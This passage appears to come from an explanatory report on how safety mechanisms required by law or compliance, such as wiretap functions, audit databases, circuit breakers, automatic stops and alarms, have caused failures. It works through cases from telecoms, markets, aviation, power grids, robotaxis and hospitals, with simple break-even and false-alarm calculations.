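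In Athens in 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped about 100 phones on Vodafone Greece's network, including those of the prime minister and several of his ministers, by using the network's own interception functions. Ericsson, the Swedish maker of Vodafone's telephone switches, had written these functions into its software so that operators could comply with national wiretap laws. Vodafone received them in a 2003 upgrade but had not bought the separate product for ordering and recording taps. In 2004, the intruders installed hidden software that turned the functions on and sent copies of calls to a set of prepaid phones. Vodafone had no log of taps to check and noticed nothing until early 2005, when a change to the hidden software disrupted text messages and Ericsson traced the fault. A Greek regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million.

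The Athens case is "driven by compliance" because Ericsson chose this design to meet laws in the countries where it sold switches. An independent log, regularly compared with the taps running on the switches, would have exposed the extra taps while still allowing lawful ones.

The American repairs have been less straightforward. In December 2024, CISA (2024) and its partners issued guidance on hardening communications networks, which, according to Fortune, urged encryption, centralisation and consistent monitoring. Officials also advised people to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. This protects the content from intruders in a phone company's network, but it also prevents investigators with a court order from reading it there. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA also obliges companies to secure their networks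 against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling that November and relied on voluntary commitments by the companies, which were still required to provide access for investigators.

### One database of every trade

A stored record stays exposed for as long as somebody keeps it, whereas a wiretap captures calls only while it runs. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of every order, quote and trade in US shares and options. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, took months to work out the causes from scattered records. In 2012 it ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build a single record. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), they reported it fully in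 place in July 2024.

The SEC also required personal details about every investor with a securities account, which the CAT holds in a separate customer database. Robert Cook, the president of FINRA, whose subsidiary built and runs the CAT, objected in January 2025 in *CAT Should Be Modified to Cease Collecting Personal Information on Retail Investors*. He argued that regulators were storing data on millions of people who weren't suspected of anything, and that they seldom needed a name so quickly that they couldn't ask the broker for it.

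Brokers keep these details anyway, so a central copy adds to the exposure without replacing any of it. Suppose that 100 brokers each hold data on a million customers, that each has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, and that a breach exposes everything. On average, thieves get

100 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 records a year.

A central copy of all 100 million records, with the same 1% annual chance of a breach, adds an average of another million exposed records a year, and a single breach exposes everybody at once. The central database would need a breach chance of no more than 0.1%, a tenth of a typical broker's, to limit the increase in average loss to 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why good security at the centre may not be enough to justify the extra copy.

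The SEC removed the personal data in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out Social Security numbers, account numbers and dates of birth. In February 2025 it dropped the requirement to report names, addresses and years of birth for individual Americans. Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025) explains that the agency feared thieves could use these details to impersonate customers and get into their accounts. A month later, Cook's *Eliminating All PII from CAT* pointed out that some personal data remained. In January 2026 the SEC approved changes that let the exchanges delete the older data and stop collecting details of foreign investors and companies.

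The CAT still holds a coded identifier for each customer, so regulators can follow one person's trading across several brokers without knowing who that person is. When something looks wrong, they ask the broker for the name. This keeps most of the safety benefit, but the requests go through an older system, and an industry group told the SEC that a single response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers.

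No breach of the CAT has come to light. The American Securities Association, a trade group that wants the coded identifier removed as well, cites a leak at the SEC. InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026) reports that an SEC employee let her adult son see an investigation file, and that he posted a screenshot on X. The file came from the agency's enforcement case system, not the CAT, but the episode shows that insiders can misuse access. That is relevant to the CAT because it must support at least 3,000 simultaneous users.

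The CAT is "required by law", and the new failure mode it risks creating has not occurred so far. Its benefit is easier to document. CAT LLC (2026), the company through which the exchanges and FINRA own the database, cites a scheme that SEC staff uncovered using CAT data, in which a trader made at least $47 million by buying and selling ahead of a firm's large orders.

But regulators have come to depend on this one database. FINRA retired its older audit trail in 2021, and CAT LLC sees no realistic fallback. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT from 29 exchanges and associations and pay for it with money appropriated by Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, describes the plan as an end to decentralised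 governance. The plan would also make market surveillance depend on congressional funding, so a budget dispute could interrupt it. CAT LLC had already raised the question of a funding shortfall in June, and the SEC has underestimated the load before. It expected 58 billion records a day, but the CAT received an average of 788 billion in early 2026.

### Chats that users had deleted

A single court order can create a sensitive archive. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright, and they argued that deleted chats might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. Under the order, it had to keep deleted chats from the free service and most individual subscriptions. Enterprise and Edu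 customers were exempt.

OpenAI's general duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the judge approved in October. The company still had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue saving chats from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. No theft of the saved chats is publicly known. The retention was "required by law", although the order was meant to preserve evidence and was not a safety mandate.

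A narrower order might have met the publishers' need. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. To address the publishers' fair concern that users might delete the chats that mattered, OpenAI could have sampled new chats at random before users deleted them, then erased the rest on schedule.

### Monitoring software that stops what it watches

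On 8 February 2016, doctors at a US hospital were examining a sedated patient's heart through a catheter when the screen showing the patient's measurements went black. According to Softpedia, the computer's antivirus software had started its hourly scan during the procedure, which blocked the monitoring program, Merge Hemo, from receiving the catheter's data and caused it to crash. Alder (2016), in *Anti-Malware Scan Stops Cardiac Catheterization Procedure*, reports that staff took about five minutes to restart the program and the doctors then finished the procedure successfully.

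Hospitals could easily fix this without losing the protection by following the manufacturer's instructions to scan only vulnerable files and skip medical images and patient data. Healthcare Dive reports that an investigation blamed the customer for setting up the scanner wrongly. But according to Softpedia, the manufacturer did the investigating and reported this finding to the FDA. The manufacturer had an interest in the result. The monitor also had a design weakness, because it went black when it briefly lost access to a file.

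US health privacy rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) call for procedures against malicious software, but class them as "addressable", meaning that a hospital may adopt a reasonable alternative if it documents why. Because the rules allow alternatives, the hospital's use of a scanner is best graded as "driven by compliance", though nobody has published its reason for installing the scanner.

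On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, by Microsoft's estimate. Falcon monitors computers for attacks and runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole machine. The update contained new detection rules that used 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checks had passed the update. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start up properly to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

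There is some evidence that compliance rules helped put Falcon on so many important computers. A 2021 presidential order led US federal agencies to install this type of software, and the payment-card industry's security standard, which binds merchants by contract, calls for protection against malware. Large regulated organisations were heavy users, which helps to explain how a failure on so few machines caused so much disruption. However, none of these rules named CrowdStrike, required software that runs in the kernel, or required every machine to be updated at once. Competitors' customers faced the same rules and kept working, and ransomware gives any large company a reason to buy such a product.

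Microsoft pointed to a different rule, a 2009 commitment to the European Commission to give other security companies the same access to Windows that its own security products have. But equal access need not mean kernel access, because Microsoft could have moved its own products out of the kernel too. The outage as a whole is best graded "voluntary counterpart", because there is no evidence of why most customers bought Falcon, but "driven by compliance" fits the federal agencies. Two changes since the outage leave the monitoring in place. CrowdStrike now releases files like the one that caused the outage in stages and lets customers delay them, and Microsoft is working on ways to run security software outside the kernel.

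OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024 began when engineers tried to make its services more reliable by deploying a new telemetry service to measure its Kubernetes control planes. Kubernetes is software that organises OpenAI's servers into clusters. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers it, and nodes, the servers that handle users' requests. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes a failure that developed in four steps.

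1. The new service made every node send the control plane demanding requests, and the cost of each request grew with the size of the cluster.
2. In most of the large clusters, the control plane collapsed under the load.
3. Services could no longer look up one another's addresses, which they need the control plane to do. Stored copies of the addresses hid the problem for up to 20 minutes while the rollout continued.
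4. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the telemetry service, and the overload had locked them out.

Testing found nothing because the load grows faster than the number of nodes. If n nodes each send a request that takes work proportional to n, the total load grows with n². If a test cluster has 100 nodes and a production cluster has 5,000, the production cluster is 50 times larger, but its control plane has to handle 2,500 times the load. OpenAI had checked how much processing power and memory the new service would use, but not how much load it would place on the control plane.

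All of OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT, were down or badly degraded for parts of the next four hours and 22 minutes. Engineers recovered by shrinking clusters, blocking new requests and adding capacity to the control plane until they could remove the telemetry service. OpenAI then planned more careful staged rollouts, an emergency way for engineers to reach the control plane, and changes to let nodes keep working without it. Nobody had required OpenAI to collect the telemetry, but a legal duty to collect similar data could produce the same failure.

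### A beacon with its own battery

An emergency locator transmitter helps rescuers find an aircraft after a crash. It has its own battery because it must work when the aircraft has lost all power. On 12 July 2013, that battery set fire to a parked, empty Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 787 at Heathrow. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated the fire and published its *Report on the serious incident to Boeing B787-8, ET-AOP* (2015). An earlier AAIB bulletin (2014) noted that no other system in the same part of the fuselage stored enough energy to start a fire.

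The battery's wires had crossed and become trapped under a cover plate, probably creating a short circuit. Air Cargo News' *Lithium powered ELT likely cause of Ethiopian Airlines 2013 Heathrow fire* (2015) quotes the investigators' finding that the battery's safety features failed to contain the fault in a single cell. The neighbouring cells then overheated and burst. The FAA's *B787 ELT Battery Fire Investigation* adds that the burning material ignited the composite fuselage. The fire kept spreading slowly long after the battery had spent its energy.

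Nobody was hurt, but the fire substantially damaged the aircraft and closed Heathrow for about 90 minutes, according to AVweb's *ELT Short Circuit Caused 787 Fire At Heathrow*. Earlier tests had indicated that a short circuit would only drain the battery, but those tests did not account for insulation that trapped the heat.

International standards from ICAO, which member states apply through national law, required an airliner of this size and age to carry two beacons, at least one of them automatic. US rules exempt airliners on scheduled flights from carrying an automatic one. The beacon is therefore "required by law" for an aircraft like this one, though the choice of a lithium battery, taken alone, would be "driven by compliance". After the fire, the FAA ordered airlines with US-registered 787s to inspect the beacons for trapped wires or remove them. Removal eliminated the hazard but also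 the beacon's benefit, which inspection preserved.

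## What happens when a rule requires an automatic stop?

An automatic stop halts a system when a measurement crosses a limit, whereas logs, databases and beacons help people respond to trouble. An automatic stop may fail to halt the system in a real emergency, or it may halt the system when there is no danger, which is called a spurious stop. Moving the limit usually reduces one error but increases the other. For example, a more sensitive smoke alarm will miss fewer fires but go off more often over burnt toast.

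Suppose that a system has d real emergencies a year and that each does harm H if nothing stops it. The stop fails with chance q when it is needed, it also causes s spurious stops a year, and every stop costs C. Without the mechanism, the expected harm is dH a year. With it, each emergency that it catches costs C instead of H, so the yearly total is

d(1 − q)C + dqH + sC

The mechanism is worth having if this total is smaller than dH, which simplifies to

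d(1 − q)(H − C) > sC

With d = 0.01, q = 0.1, H = 100 and C = 1, up to 0.89 spurious stops a year are tolerable. If C rises to 10 because more people depend on the system, the limit falls to 0.081, or about one every twelve years. A more reliable mechanism would hardly help, since even one that never failed would raise the limit only to 0.09. A stop that did little harm when lawmakers required it can therefore come to do more harm than it prevents, even if the mechanism stays the same. The same calculation applies to AI, whether the stop is an order like the one that took two models offline in June 2026 or a shutdown mechanism built into a data centre.

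The formula assumes that a stop does not change how often trouble occurs. That assumption is doubtful in financial markets, because traders can anticipate a halt.

### Four days of circuit breakers in China

Between June and August 2015, China's CSI 300 share index lost 45%. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) responded with a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that halts all trading when an index moves too far in one day. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day.

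*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports when each halt occurred. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, trading stopped at 1:12 p.m. with the index down 5%. It resumed 15 minutes later, and within seven minutes the index was down 7% and the market had closed. On Thursday 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening, and the second at 9:58, a time that HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) confirms. Investors had about 13 minutes of trading that day. The CSRC suspended the breaker that evening. By then, share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

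Many critics blamed a "magnet effect". Someone who has to sell shares would normally spread the orders over time to avoid driving down the price. If a halt looks likely, the seller places the orders sooner, because waiting may mean not selling at all. This pushes the index closer to the limit and gives other sellers the same reason to hurry. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the argument in a two-period model in 1994. If the argument is right, a circuit breaker causes some halts outside the emergencies it was meant for.

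Jian and colleagues tested the idea on second-by-second prices of index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date. They looked for three signs as the index neared a limit: a greater chance that the next price would be lower, higher volatility, and more frequent jumps in price. Only the jumps became more likely, and the demand to trade rose while the supply of standing orders did not. They also examined a period without circuit breakers in which the index moved far enough to have triggered a halt. In that period, closeness to the limit had no significant effect on jumps, which makes the breaker a more credible cause.

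*The impacts of circuit breakers on China's stock market* (Li, Hou and Zhang, 2021) found significant downward magnet effects in Shanghai, for both the index and individual shares. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made trading take longer to settle on a price.

But the market had other reasons to fall. A ban on sales by shareholders with more than 5% of a company was about to expire. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) reports that some analysts expected these shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares. Jian and colleagues write that no major economic news arrived in those four days. That claim is questionable, because a weak manufacturing survey came out on the Monday, and on the Thursday the central bank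 lowered the yuan's daily reference rate by the most since August.

Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets* quotes a CSRC spokesman who denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump. Lee and Shen (2016), in *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, report that the same spokesman said its negative effect had outweighed its positive one. Both statements are plausible. Prices would probably have fallen anyway, and the breaker seems to have hastened the last part of each fall. No statistical method can determine by how much, because the breaker was triggered on only two days.

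The spacing of the limits is easier to criticise. Only two percentage points separated a pause from a closure, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had reason to do it immediately. US exchanges had made the same mistake in 1997. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts that on 27 October 1997 the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. Within 24 minutes of the restart the index fell another 200 points, and the exchanges closed for the day. SEC staff later pointed out that the index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would justify a halt. By their account, the first halt was close to a spurious stop. The exchanges raised the limits to 10%, 20% and 30% the following year.

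The Chinese breaker is "required by law", including the two limits and the closure.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

After the flash crash of May 2010, US regulators introduced stops for individual securities too. Under the "limit up-limit down" plan, trading in a share or fund pauses for at least five minutes if its quoted price stays at the edge of a permitted band for more than 15 seconds. In 2015, the band for the most heavily traded securities was 10% either side of a recent price until 9:45 a.m. and 5% for most of the rest of the day.

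On 24 August 2015, a slump in Asian share prices spread to New York. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the SEC counted 1,278 trading pauses. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them exchange-traded funds (ETFs), so each of these products paused about three times on average.

An ETF holds a basket of shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Dealers normally keep the two prices close by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning they often could not tell what the basket was worth. According to the SEC research note summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35. A dealer who bought a cheap fund also risked being unable to resell it if trading paused. In the opening minutes, the volume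 of standing orders for exchange-traded products close to the market price was more than 90% below normal.

The rules for restarting trading then prolonged the trouble. NYSE Arca, which listed most US ETFs, reopened a paused security with an auction. If the security had last sold for more than $50, the auction price could differ from that sale price by at most 1%. The exchange later conceded in a Federal Register notice (2015) that its limits had been too narrow.

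Suppose that panic selling drives a fund down to $60 while its holdings are still worth $80. The auction can reopen it at $60.60 at most. Buyers then push the price up to the edge of the 5% band, at $63.63, and trigger another pause. If this repeats, the fund goes through four of these pauses, lasting at least 20 minutes in total, before it can trade at $80. During that time, limits meant to prevent wrong prices would keep the fund's price below the value of its holdings.

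The pauses were also partly a symptom of the turmoil. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. Funds that lost the most standing orders were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the fewest. Late openings don't explain everything either, since a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares swung wildly even though all of those shares had opened on time. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*, a commentary from the fund industry's trade association, argues that the pauses worked and that the exchanges' uncoordinated reopening rules were the problem. The association had an interest in not blaming the funds, but the number of repeat pauses supports its view.

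The opposite error occurred the same morning. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 was supposed to halt the whole US market for 15 minutes. The published index fell only 5.2%, because it used Friday's closing prices for shares that the NYSE had not yet opened for trading. Calculated from actual trades, the fall was 8%. The market-wide halt therefore failed to trigger, while more than a thousand individual halts did. A market-wide halt might have given the NYSE time to open the remaining shares, though nobody can be sure it would have helped.

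The exchanges have since amended the plan. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses* describes a 2016 change that bases the first band on the previous day's closing price if a security has no opening trade. Under the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), a paused security stays paused everywhere until its main exchange reopens it, unless that exchange has a technical breakdown. Some exchanges also began to widen the auction limits in steps when buyers and sellers could not agree on a price within them. The MWCB Working Group reported that in March 2020, funds with these widening limits were less likely than funds without them to pause again after a market-wide halt. The exchanges list different funds, which may account for some of the difference, but the result suggests that widening the limits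 helps.

Financial Advisor's *ETFs, Flash Crashes and the Blame Game* calls that morning's events an "unintended consequence" of the plan. The pauses were "required by law". The narrow auction limits were "driven by compliance", since the plan let each exchange decide how to reopen.

### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker was seriously tested in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. By then, its limits were falls in the S&P 500 of 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous close. Each of the first two halts trading for 15 minutes, at most once a day, and the third closes the market for the rest of the day. The index reached the first limit on four days that month.

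| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On each day the index fell further after trading resumed, but it never reached the second limit of 13%. On 16 March it came within a percentage point of that limit and then reversed, which is hard to reconcile with a strong magnet effect there. Under China's limits, the same price movements would have closed the US market for the day on all four dates, three times after less than six minutes of trading. On 18 March, the closure would have shut investors out of a substantial recovery.

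The MWCB Working Group concludes that the halts appear to have calmed the market without causing harm, and that the evidence does not show a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. These conclusions deserve some caution because the group consisted of exchanges, FINRA and advisers from trading firms, and it could not observe the same four days without a halt. It also had little data on any rush towards the first limit, since three of the halts came almost immediately after the opening, one of them after a single second, which left traders little time to rush. Research by WFE, the exchanges' global trade association, examined behaviour just before the halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading. This is better evidence against a magnet effect, although WFE also has an interest in the answer.

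Some trading continued after the stop. More than 9,000 shares and funds halted on time, but the Chicago exchange for index futures halted trading by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during those delays. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the public record after the halts had begun. The futures exchange now resumes trading five minutes before the stock exchanges, which gives investors a price to go by when shares reopen.

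Halts in single securities have a reasonable record in Europe as well. Shearman's *European Securities and Markets Authority Publishes Evidence on…* summarises a study of 10,000 halts between April and December 2016. Prices were significantly less volatile after the halts, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Together, these results suggest that China's trouble came more from the limits it chose than from halting trading, though its many individual investors may also have been quicker to panic.

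### Knight Capital and the stop that was missing

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because nothing stopped its computers from sending orders. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a software update a few days earlier. A technician copied new code to seven servers but missed an eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old program called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg was supposed to stop after filling a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and never retested the program. When the market opened, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

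The SEC's market access rule, in force since July 2011, required brokers to have controls that block orders once a preset capital limit is exceeded. Knight had limits, but it had not connected them to anything that could block the faulty router's orders. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. At an even pace, that is about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have acted within the first second. Instead, Knight relied on staff watching a screen that showed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

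While orders were still going out, Knight's engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too. Staff had also had a chance to prevent the episode, because Knight's systems sent them 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

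The case for a stop was strong under the break-even formula. Suppose a $460 million loss occurs once in 20 years, an automatic block fails one time in ten, and each stop costs the broker $1 million. The block is then worth having even if it causes 20 spurious stops a year. The frequency of the loss and the cost of a stop are guesses, but the cost may well have been modest because the faulty router handled roughly 1% of US share trading and customers could have sent their orders to other brokers.

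Knight believed it had complied. In its review before the deadline, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which was not the certification the rule required. The SEC (2013) obtained a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

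The missing block was "required by law", so its absence shows that a rule did not work rather than that it created a new way to fail. A duty to test the stop by simulating a runaway router would have exposed the gap, and would have added little risk if Knight had tested away from the live market.

### Solar inverters with the same limit

If Knight's router had stopped, the rest of the market would have kept trading. An automatic stop has very different consequences when hundreds of thousands of machines have the same limit and reach it at the same time.

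Europe's power grid runs at 50 hertz. The frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. From the mid-2000s, Germany's connection rules required small solar installations to disconnect immediately if the frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. The inverter, which converts the panels' output into the grid's alternating current, did this automatically. This was a sensible precaution for a single house, because a high frequency can be a sign of trouble on the grid and losing the output of one roof would make no noticeable difference.

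By the end of 2011, however, Germany had about 25 gigawatts of solar capacity. The continental grid keeps about 3 gigawatts in reserve to cover sudden losses, which equals the output of 300,000 inverters delivering 10 kilowatts each. If many more than that disconnected at once on a sunny day, a surplus of power would become a shortage too large for the reserve to cover. The frequency has risen high enough to trigger such a disconnection. When the European grid split into three parts on 4 November 2006, it reached about 51.4 hertz in one of them, but no solar panels were producing because it was after 10 p.m.

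In the break-even formula, C is close to zero when one inverter stops, but a million inverters stopping at once can do more than a million times as much harm. Germany therefore changed its rules to keep inverters from all stopping together. Since 2012, new ones have had to reduce their output gradually above 50.2 hertz, by 40% for each additional hertz, and disconnect only at 51.5. At 50.7 hertz, an inverter cuts its output by 20%. A July 2012 regulation also ordered a retrofit of about 315,000 older installations. Technicians set the old inverters that could not reduce their output gradually to one of several cut-off frequencies, so that they would disconnect in groups.

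The feared mass disconnection never happened. The original limit was set in technical connection rules, not a statute, but it was in effect required by law because an owner could not connect without it.

### The robotaxi that stopped and then moved

An inverter stops by disconnecting, but a car on a busy street has more than one way to stop, and the safest one depends on what has just happened. Regulators use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle must reach when it cannot continue its trip. California requires driverless cars to be able to reach this condition if their technology fails, and cites a complete stop as an example in its definition.

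On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but still hit her and ran over her before stopping. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, reconstructed the manoeuvre. The software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. It also lost track of the pedestrian, although a camera showed her legs throughout. Cruise had designed the car to respond to minor side collisions by leaving the traffic lane before stopping. The car ended the manoeuvre early because it detected abnormal wheel movement, and this second automatic stop limited the harm after the first had failed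 to prevent it.

The state's rule explains only a small part of this. It did not require the car to pull over, and staying in place would have satisfied the definition. The rule also concerned failures of the driving technology, whereas Cruise's software was responding to a crash. Cruise had other reasons to want its cars out of the way. City officials had complained for months about robotaxis that stopped in traffic and blocked fire engines. California law also requires human drivers who have damaged only property to stop at the nearest place that will not impede traffic, while drivers who have injured somebody must stop at the scene. Cruise's design followed the same distinction, but the software put this crash in the wrong category.

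The pull-over is therefore "driven by compliance" at most. Cruise would probably have built something similar without the rule, because a car that stops dead after every scrape is also hazardous. The design error was letting the car move when its software had not identified what it had hit. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so they would stay stopped after a crash like this one. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

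A better rule could require a car that has hit something to stay put until a person confirms that it is safe to move. That would have protected the pedestrian in San Francisco, but it would also make every such car depend on a remote operator and a working data link. The same kind of dependence left robotaxis waiting in traffic during the city's blackout in December 2025.

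## What happens when a rule requires warnings or automatic correction?

A warning leaves a system running and relies on a person to act, so it protects nobody if people have stopped believing it. How far they should believe it depends heavily on how rare the danger is. Suppose that danger is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and that an alarm sounds in 99% of the dangerous cases (its sensitivity) and in 1% of the safe ones. A million checks then include 100 dangerous cases, of which the alarm catches 99, and 999,900 safe ones, which produce 9,999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is

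99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 in 100. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would make almost no difference. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. A rule that sets only a minimum sensitivity can therefore make matters worse, since greater sensitivity usually brings more false alarms.

People adjust to such odds. In experiments that the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were correct. An operator who did this with the alarm above would respond to about one alarm in 100, real or false, and so miss about 99% of the real dangers. Operators usually have other clues about which alarms matter, but false alarms still reduce their trust, as they have among airline crews whose terrain warnings react to false GPS signals.

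### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Bedside monitors can sound many alarms that need no action. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes research based on 551 hours of video from a children's hospital. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 needed action, or about 1 in 235, and the nurses' median response time was 10.4 minutes. Some of that delay may have been sound judgement, since a nurse who knows the patient can often guess that an alarm is false.

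The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) drew national attention to the problem. The commission, a private body that accredits US hospitals, cited an estimate that 85% to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical response. Its database held 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. In one 2010 case, alarms signalled a head-injury patient's racing heart and falling blood oxygen for about an hour. Staff responded only when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing, and he died several days later.

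These figures cover more than alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms because they hear too many. Somebody had wrongly switched off an alarm in 36 of the 98 events, but in 30 the alarm was missing or inadequate, and in 25 staff could not hear it everywhere they needed to, so some of these patients needed more warning. The Joint Commission also cautioned that most hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the counts cannot show how common the events are or whether they are rising.

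Safety standards for patient monitors call for alarms, but hospitals can choose many of the limits that trigger them and often keep the factory settings. Alarm fatigue therefore best fits the grade "driven by compliance".

According to The Joint Commission's *Alarm system safety* (2013), a new accreditation rule that took effect in 2014 required hospitals to identify their most important alarms that year and consider whether particular signals were needed. From 2016, they also had to train staff and set rules on who may change an alarm's limits or switch it off. An earlier goal, in force in 2003 and 2004, had focused on whether alarms worked, had suitable settings and were loud enough. The commission dropped it in 2005 because it thought the issue had received enough attention.

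It is unknown whether the newer requirement has saved lives. KFF Health News' *‘I Feel Like I’m In Jail’* reported in 2019 that no national data showed whether false and unnecessary alarms had become less common. Individual units have reduced their alarms. A 20-bed intensive care unit cut them from about 88 to 59 per patient per day by changing the default limits on its heart monitors. But if 10% of the original alarms needed action and the change removed only unnecessary ones, the share needing action would have risen to only about 15%, which may not be enough to restore trust.

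Researchers also lack a common measure of alarm fatigue. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) found 27 methods of assessing it, mostly questionnaires, in 32 publications. The requirement remains in force as part of The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026.

### A drug alert that was hard to ignore

A hospital can make a warning harder to ignore by blocking an order until the doctor responds. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested such a "hard stop" in a randomised trial published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed.

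The trial ran from August 2006 to February 2007 and involved nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned half to the new alert. If a clinician in this group ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other, the computer blocked the order and displayed an explanation. The clinician could get around the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, the order went through and a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was normal practice.

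| | Alert group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered the alert, or would have | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

Strom and Schinnar write in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011) that clinicians with the alert were 88% less likely to reorder the drug. That figure comes from an adjusted odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common. The reordering rate was 42.8% with the alert and 86.5% without it, a reduction of about half. This is still a large effect, although it weakened after the first three months.

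The alert also delayed treatment that four patients needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the risk serious enough to stop the trial about a month early. The board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the control group.

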